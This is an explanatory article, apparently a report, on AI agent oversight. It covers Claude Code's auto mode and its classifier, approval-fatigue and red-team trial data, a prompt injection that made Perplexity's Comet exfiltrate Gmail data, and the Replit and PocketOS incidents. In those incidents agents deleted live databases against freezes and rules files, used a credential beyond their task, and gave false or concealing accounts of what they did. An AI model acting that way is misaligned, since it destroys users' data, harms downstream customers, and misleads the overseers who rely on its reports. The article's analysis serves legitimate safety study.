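Perplexity relies more on users to judge where to send the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented containment measures for Comet beyond defences against prompt injection. Those defences failed at least once, when researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a comment on a Reddit page and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet went to the user's Gmail account and stole information from it. When Consumer Reports asked about this, Perplexity replied that users can stay safe by "avoiding sites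 that they don't trust". Shivan Sahib, Brave's vice president of privacy and security, objected that attackers can put such instructions in comments on legitimate sites.

Google's advice to monitor the agent is better than this because it doesn't require users to guess which pages are safe. But it has a similar weakness because, according to Google's help page, the instructions may be visible to the agent and hidden from the user. Someone watching closely would see an ordinary page of comments, and the first sign of trouble might be Gemini opening her email.

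## Claude Code and the user's approval

Google relies on people to watch auto browse while it works. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic long relied by default on people to approve actions beforehand. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, does most of the checking. Anthropic justifies the change with unusually detailed data on how people respond to approval prompts. Most of the data are its own.

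### Six permission modes

A permission mode sets what Claude Code can do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the manual page as it stood in September 2026, lists six:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What Anthropic suggests it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work, reviewing every action |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, common file commands | Code the user is already reviewing |
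| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to safety checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance | Locked-down automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated environments only |

In "Don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. Manual mode is still called "default" in settings files, although it is no longer the default for most sessions. A user at a terminal can switch between several of these modes by pressing Shift+Tab.

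### From "a safe default" to auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve it first. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), called asking before every file change and command "a safe default" but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Some users had responded by turning off the checks altogether. Anthropic presented auto mode as "a middle path" that reduces risk compared with bypass mode but "doesn't eliminate it entirely", and recommended running it in isolated environments.

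Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the same month, was franker about who would benefit. It called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action by hand.

All Claude Code users could choose auto mode by 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in it from 14 August. By then Anthropic had changed its basis for comparison and tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". It reported that the mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure.

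Anthropic then extended the default to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to its changelog for late September. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans, in most Claude apps, whose users include people who have never written a program.

The October update says without qualification that in auto mode "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". In the late November manual, however, Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review on sensitive operations. Anthropic recommended isolated environments in March, but by September the manual listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence.

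Anthropic's statements from March and August can both be true. Anthropic improved the classifier between the two, and auto mode could also be worse than a careful reviewer but better than the average one. If so, the case for making auto mode the default depends on how the average user reviews approval prompts, and on whether careful users notice that they now have to ask for them.

### How auto mode decides

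In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits afterwards. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

According to Anthropic's description in March, the classifier makes a fast first pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. The second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

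The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. A separate check scans those contents for prompt injection before the agent reads them.

Anthropic says that, by default, the classifier blocks changes to production systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. The user sees a notification, but permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

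This keeps a long task moving, but a classifier's refusal differs from that of a person who can explain the objection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another approach after a refusal. That is fine if the user objected to the method, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose.

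Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the classifier will block Claude from sending code to a shared repository. However, Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and the limit can disappear along with the message that set it. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule in the settings. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. For example, a user who wants to let Claude overwrite a shared branch has to name the branch.

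### What people did under the old default

A month before auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how people were using its agents. The study drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could analyse only individual actions on the API. To protect privacy, they used Claude to classify the material and did not read it themselves.

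For Claude Code, the researchers measured how long turns lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It declined somewhat after mid-January.

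These long turns are rare. Someone who had 100 turns a day would get one about every ten days. Still, 45 minutes is a long time to watch an agent, and a user who has stepped away can't interrupt it.

Experience made a larger difference to everyday supervision. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

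Anthropic interpreted the two trends together to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that automatic approval isn't the same as neglect. Anthropic says the trends could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and because some users were changing a default they had disliked from the start.

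The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These very heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The study compares them with newer users, many of whom will never use Claude Code that much.

People's reasons for interrupting also weaken the idea that interruptions replace approval. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Another was that the user had already received enough help (7%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a harmful action, though some corrections may have done so.

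Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In February, Anthropic called these stops "an important kind of oversight". According to the current manual, however, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. Auto mode therefore reduces both approval requests and clarifying questions.

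On the public API, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way. The researchers treat this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is least practical. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

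Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". A company that sells agents would naturally prefer to avoid that requirement, but Anthropic's August data give the argument some support.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% its engineers reported in March. It took this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

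An approval rate alone can't establish that users approve prompts without paying attention. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands. Its better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do push back when they care about the question and can answer it.

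A user who rejects a plan isn't necessarily making a safety decision. In Claude Code, she can choose "No, keep planning" simply because she wants a different button colour. A plan is also much easier to judge than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form, and that plans and previews of edits are the most informative.

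*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The reports can't show how common such damage is, because people don't report sessions that go well.

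Inattention to permission prompts predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues in which few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens they saw when installing software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes other research which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. But a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so low attention is partly due to how the prompts are designed.

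By August, many users no longer saw most of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half had written rules for which commands could run without approval, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program to run would allow one that deletes files.

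Anthropic's two studies interpret this kind of behaviour differently. In February, Anthropic described the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", accompanied by active monitoring. In August, it presented frequent approval and broad permission rules as signs that manual review had become a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* leans towards the August view, suggesting that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. Each interpretation is probably true of some users, but only the August one supports replacing the approval prompts.

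Auto mode should help most in the quarter of sessions that had almost no checks. But changing the default affects those sessions least, because Claude Code keeps the mode a user has chosen, and the user gets at most one offer to switch. The new default automatically moves only users who had never chosen a mode and were therefore still getting prompts. For them, the change improves safety only if the classifier stops more dangerous actions than they did when prompted.

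### The trial with 1,053 testers

To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, who thought they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%).

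Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic bases its case for the new default on the 800 commands that auto mode stopped and testers approved. Testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

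The testers were also worse at stopping the commands that auto mode missed. They stopped 137 of the 937 it caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it let through (5%). Neither stopped the other 110, about one in ten of the total. Six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so one or two difficult ones may account for many of the misses. But if the pattern is real, a person who approves prompts out of habit is a particularly weak backup for the classifier.

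Testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain this decline, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, however. Even early in a session, testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. In either case, the trial would be a poor guide to how someone would act when working on her own company's database, where she has more to lose and knows what normally runs. Anthropic's March test set included actions that its own employees had refused, so people do sometimes stop real mistakes.

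The setup may also have favoured auto mode. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so a dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task should be easier to catch. In its March article, Anthropic explained that the actions of agents that really overstep are harder to catch because they look like "reasonable problem-solving" that goes too far.

The trial also didn't compare auto mode with a better prompt. Testers might have stopped more commands if the prompt had explained in plain language what would happen, or if it had appeared only for the few riskiest actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from an action. The result is good evidence that auto mode works better than having users respond to the existing prompts, but weaker evidence that people can't supervise an agent even when the software helps them.

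### Evidence from other tests and real sessions

A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the trial, so how often it blocks harmless actions matters too. In March, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is low enough for everyday use.

Auto mode's misses were more worrying. Its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a project.

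In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The engineers tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

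Two outside companies tested auto mode before it became the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Auto mode also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known examples. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were built to defeat it.

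Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against the three recent Claude models it tested in auto mode. Attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, which has no extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models and not from auto mode.

The results for a rival product say more about this kind of safeguard. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Codex's own automatic review turned on, the figure was about 6%. An automatic reviewer can evidently make a large difference when the model is easier to fool. (OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.)

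Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and reported both companies' results itself. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but noted that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Outside research, including *Shall We Approve?* (2026), has since reported cases in which auto mode allowed harmful commands.

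The evidence closest to everyday work comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic had an AI model grade how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

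These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious, unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

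People had also chosen their own modes, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic had told them not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice did their most dangerous work with manual approval. That would make manual sessions look worse however well people reviewed them. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if people used it for longer tasks, where there are more chances for something to go wrong.

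The trial is the stronger evidence because people and auto mode faced the same commands. Together, the results make it likely that auto mode is safer than approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic's engineers judged in March that a careful reviewer may be worse off switching to auto mode, and the results don't overturn that judgment.

Anthropic publishes its commercial reasons for preferring fewer interruptions. At Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submit about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic counts this as a productivity gain, but it also measures how much less often the agent involves the user.

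### "Reviewing Claude's actions yourself"

In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode reduces risk for most users but can't eliminate it. Near the end, it adds that for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself".

Some customers already follow this advice. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each of those actions by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. He was describing how he works, and Anthropic's contract terms separately cover who bears a loss.

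Kunsman knows which of his tools can reach a production system, but many users know much less about theirs. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, in every part of the business. Its platform engineering manager says they no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". But he configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he thought a check mattered there.

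Suppose the shop owner asks Claude Code to repair the script that imports her customer records and to merge any duplicates. She thinks of this as a small coding job, but the script contains the password for the shop's production database. In Manual mode, Claude Code would have stopped and shown her a command before accessing the database. She might well have approved it without understanding it, but she would have had a chance to notice the database's name.

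In auto mode, she has to recognise the danger before there is anything to approve. Claude Code shows her a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, but the notice can't identify a later task that will reach customer data. The classifier may well stop the merge, since it blocks many changes to production systems and the destruction of records that Claude didn't create. But she asked Claude to merge duplicates, and the classifier's most common error in March was treating a vague request as consent.

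She can switch to Manual mode for this task, or keep auto mode and write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it runs particular commands. A rule is probably the better choice, because it doesn't depend on her remembering to switch and adds only a few prompts. But she has to know in advance which commands can reach the database.

Even if the user switches to approval prompts, she gets the same kind of prompt that Anthropic's testers saw when they approved 86% of dangerous commands. Someone who turns on prompts for one risky change may read them far more carefully than a paid tester in a long session. Anthropic's advice depends on that extra care, which its trial didn't measure.

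## The deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane had both given their agents the kind of written instruction that someone like the shop owner might expect to protect her production database. Lemkin's agent still deleted his live database in July 2025, and Crane's deleted his in April 2026. Both men eventually got their data back. These cases are better documented publicly than most failures of AI agents, though much of the record comes from the people involved.

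### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. Lemkin, a technology investor, runs SaaStr, a community for people in business software. According to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the company had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. The app's production database held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

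*AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one. The app also used a single database for development and live data. SaaStr had assumed there were two, and accepts some of the blame for that.

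On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database. When he asked whether it had done so during the freeze, it said yes and listed what it had done, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also told him, falsely, that the data was gone for good. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, said that a rollback could return an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverse "any database changes". Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin eventually ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and recovered his data.

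Press coverage emphasized a cover-up. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported Lemkin's claim that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, and SaaStr writes that it tried to conceal the deletion. SaaStr also gives a more ordinary explanation for the false statement about the rollback, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It may have produced a plausible answer to a question it couldn't look up. Either way, Lemkin came close to giving up on data that he could restore.

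Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Dhaka Stream quotes him as saying of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and he acknowledged that the agent had made changes during a freeze. He also pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. Lemkin asked how "anyone on planet earth" could use such a product for live systems, but kept using it after what he called "mega improvements".

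SaaStr says Masad announced those improvements within 72 hours. Replit would give each app separate development and production databases and confine the agent to the development one by default. It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that the agent could suggest a rollback instead of ruling one out. It also planned a discussion-only mode. Replit's *Plan Mode*, a later manual page, describes planning with the agent "without changing your app's code or data".

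The separate databases are the most important of these changes, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr thinks they would have prevented the deletion. It is less impressed by the planning mode, which lets users talk to the agent safely but still doesn't enforce a freeze. It advises other companies to use vibe coding for prototypes and non-critical apps.

### PocketOS, April 2026

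PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It wrote code with Cursor, an agent made by a company of the same name and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X on 25 April, describes what happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April.

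The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its systems, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used the token in a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database.

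The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have stopped it in time. It also erased the backups that Railway kept with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

As in Lemkin's case, the agent already had instructions against this. The project's rules file, which Crane showed on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, prohibited guessing, and it prohibited running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

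On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer PocketOS customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. Crane wrote that the failure "cascaded down to people who had no idea any of it was possible", none of whom had set up the agent or could have supervised it.

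News reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, described a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and when he wrote it. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Full recovery came on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent reaching someone who could restore the data.

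### Railway's account

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The post confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion, and explains that Railway recovered the data from separate "disaster backups" kept at another site. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane was therefore wrong that the recent data was gone, but the conclusion was natural because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

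Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane had instead demanded a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-failure site The Daily WTF, objects that most cloud providers don't ask programs for confirmation, because holding a valid key already signals intent. Railway's delay avoids that objection because it interrupts nobody and doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. Someone still has to notice the mistake within two days, which is easier when a whole database vanishes than when an agent merges the wrong customer records. The delay presumably wouldn't help in a case like Lemkin's, where the agent ran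 commands inside the database without deleting the storage around it.

Railway and Crane still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had used the widest kind, though he concedes that Railway's design made this kind the easiest to create. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind allows any action within one environment. If so, even the narrowest token that let PocketOS change the production site's domains could also have deleted the production volume.

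### What Cursor had promised

Crane accused the industry of marketing AI safety "faster than it ships it" and cited three of Cursor's claims. He quoted its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from harming production systems. He also cited a blog post recommending human approval for privileged operations, and said Cursor marketed Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves.

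The most important promise is in Cursor's *Agent Security*. In October 2025, six months before the deletion, the page said that any terminal command the agent suggested "requires approval by default", and recommended that users review each one. A May 2026 version kept that default and added that agents can't make arbitrary network requests under the default settings. The agent deleted PocketOS's database with a terminal command that made a network request. If the approval default was on, Cursor should have shown someone the full command and waited for approval before running it.

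Cursor may have asked for approval, and somebody may have given it without seeing the danger. Alternatively, somebody at PocketOS may have turned approvals off or allowed such commands in advance, or Cursor's safeguard may have failed. Much of Cursor's share of the blame depends on the approval setting, which Crane's post doesn't identify. The post doesn't mention a prompt from Cursor either. ServiceNow writes that the agent didn't ask for permission, which would rule out the first explanation. The Daily WTF asserts that PocketOS had turned the protections off but offers no evidence, and American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) similarly blames a configuration that didn't enforce manual approval.

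Crane's other claims are harder to match with Cursor's pages. Cursor's *Plan Mode* page describes a detailed plan that the user can edit before the agent writes any code, but doesn't call the mode read-only. Crane also doesn't say that his agent was in Plan Mode. He cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. By his account, a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". If that is accurate, a limit built into the product failed, which is more serious than a model failing to follow a written rule.

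As of 10 May, Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* didn't contain the phrase "Destructive Guardrails". The closest feature it described was a hook, a small program that checks each command and can block it, for instance when it would delete a database table. Hooks can be strong protection, but the customer has to write them.

On the same page, Cursor warns that rules like Crane's are "suggestions, not guarantees" and that there is "no security boundary between agents and your user account". Both warnings describe almost exactly what went wrong at PocketOS, but that copy of the page is from two weeks after the deletion, so Crane may not have had the chance to read them beforehand.

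The page also partly supports Crane's complaint. It introduces Cursor's security controls as "hard boundaries" that work regardless of what the model suggests. Further down, Cursor says that its allowlist of pre-approved commands is only "best-effort", and that the file for hiding data from the agent is a convenience, not a security boundary. Someone who read only the introduction would expect more protection than the details offer. But Cursor published these limits, and it had warned about the allowlist as early as October 2025. The charge that Cursor's safety is mostly marketing is overstated unless the approval step failed.

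Crane also admitted that PocketOS had stored the token, writing that "we would never have stored it" had the company known what it could do. The token was a working credential for PocketOS's hosting account, and it was in a file the agent could read. Crane blames Railway for not warning him how powerful it was, and Railway largely accepts this. He can't blame Cursor for the missing warning, because Cursor had no part in creating the token. PocketOS should have been more careful even with a token that could only change domains, since anyone who found it could have taken the company's website offline.

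### Cursor's new default

A month after the deletion, Cursor moved further from manual approval, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May and made Auto-review the recommended default on 29 May. In its changelog, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor advertises longer work with "fewer approval prompts and safer execution". In the blog post *Auto-review*, it cites approval fatigue as a reason for the change and notes that agents on a user's machine often run near credentials and can reach production systems.

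Under Auto-review, shell commands run where possible in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. Sandboxed commands can't reach Railway's address by default, so a command like the one at PocketOS would go to a classifier, which can read related files before deciding whether to allow it. Cursor's separate protection against deleting files probably wouldn't apply, because the storage was on Railway's computers.

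The classifier might well stop a command that contains the word "volumeDelete". But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held live data. To detect the danger, the classifier would have to check what the agent hadn't. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow dangerous commands and block safe ones.

Since October, users have also been able to make Cursor ask before it reads files outside the project. The setting is off by default, and it would have protected Crane's token only if the file was outside the project he had open.

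### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply quoted his rule against guessing, followed by "that's exactly what I did". According to the reply, the agent had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The reply ended with a list of the principles the agent had violated. Crane called it "the agent on the record, in writing", and it was a major reason his post became famous.

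The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to follow the conversation so far. Here the conversation included the rules, the deletion and a request to account for it, so a contrite list of broken rules was a likely continuation whether or not the rules had influenced the decision. The Daily WTF remarks that the model would confess to killing John F. Kennedy if asked in the right way. Futurism's *Claude AI Deletes Company Database* also cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

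One rule the agent quoted in its reply forbids destructive git commands, which act on the stored history of code. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, but the agent treated it as a much worse violation of the same rule. That is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent had considered the rule before acting.

An explanation like this can still be a useful lead, especially if it comes from the same session, where the model can reread the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. ServiceNow asked Crane whether he had used the same session or a new one, and advises companies to rely on session logs. Railway confirmed both the command and the token, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the agent's account.

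Lemkin's case shows the danger of taking such text at face value. His agent said that a rollback was impossible as definitely as Crane's agent described its violations. Lemkin could test that claim by pressing a button, but nobody can test an agent's claims about its motives that way. SaaStr's statement that the Replit agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty calls for the same caution, because a log may show the empty results but wouldn't record panic.

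### Dividing the causes

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Acted during the freeze, then wrongly ruled out recovery | Deleted storage without being asked to and without checking what it held |
| Agent product | Gave the agent access to live data and couldn't enforce a freeze | Required approval by default, but the setting in use is unknown |
| Host | Replit itself, which had a working rollback | Deleted at once through the API and made broad tokens easy to create |
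| Customer | Assumed that test and live data were separate | Left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup elsewhere |

Both incidents began with a model's error. ServiceNow nonetheless maintains that the model at PocketOS "didn't fail" and that everything around it did. This understates the fault of a model that deleted a database on a guess, and ServiceNow sells software for governing agents, so it benefits if companies blame the systems around the model. But the argument has some merit. Crane stressed that he was using Anthropic's flagship model, to answer anyone who would tell him to buy a better one. If the best model he could buy still made this mistake, he needed safeguards that would protect his data when the model was wrong.

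The most important causes are therefore the ones whose removal would have saved the data whatever the model did. At Replit, a separate production database would have saved it. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but the token worked in both, so the separation didn't stop the agent. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented this deletion, and Railway's 48-hour delay would have given PocketOS time to undo it. Most of the responsibility probably belongs to PocketOS and Railway, though people can reasonably dispute how much belongs to each. Cursor's share could be small or large, depending on the missing setting.

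Many of Crane's readers blamed him entirely. In *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, Boran (2026) quotes a popular reply that called Crane's post a scathing indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault", and judges the reply "not entirely wrong". The Daily WTF is more careful, faulting Railway for deleting backups along with a volume and PocketOS for keeping its recent backups with the same company that held the live data. Crane left his own company out when he called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure".

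Lemkin deserves less of the blame for his loss than Crane does. Replit's product attracts people who build software without a developer, and they can't be expected to ask whether two databases are actually separate, while PocketOS is a software company whose customers depend on it to look after their records. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected", and added that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". Railway, for example, designed its API on the assumption that whoever sent a deletion request knew what it would delete.

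Railway's own proposals deserve some scepticism too. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's official connection for AI tools, which offers only a fixed set of actions, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The agent at PocketOS sent its command directly to the API with a token it had found. An agent that finds another such token could bypass the official connection in the same way. (Who has to pay for such a loss is a separate matter, which depends largely on the contracts. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.)

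### What incident reports can show

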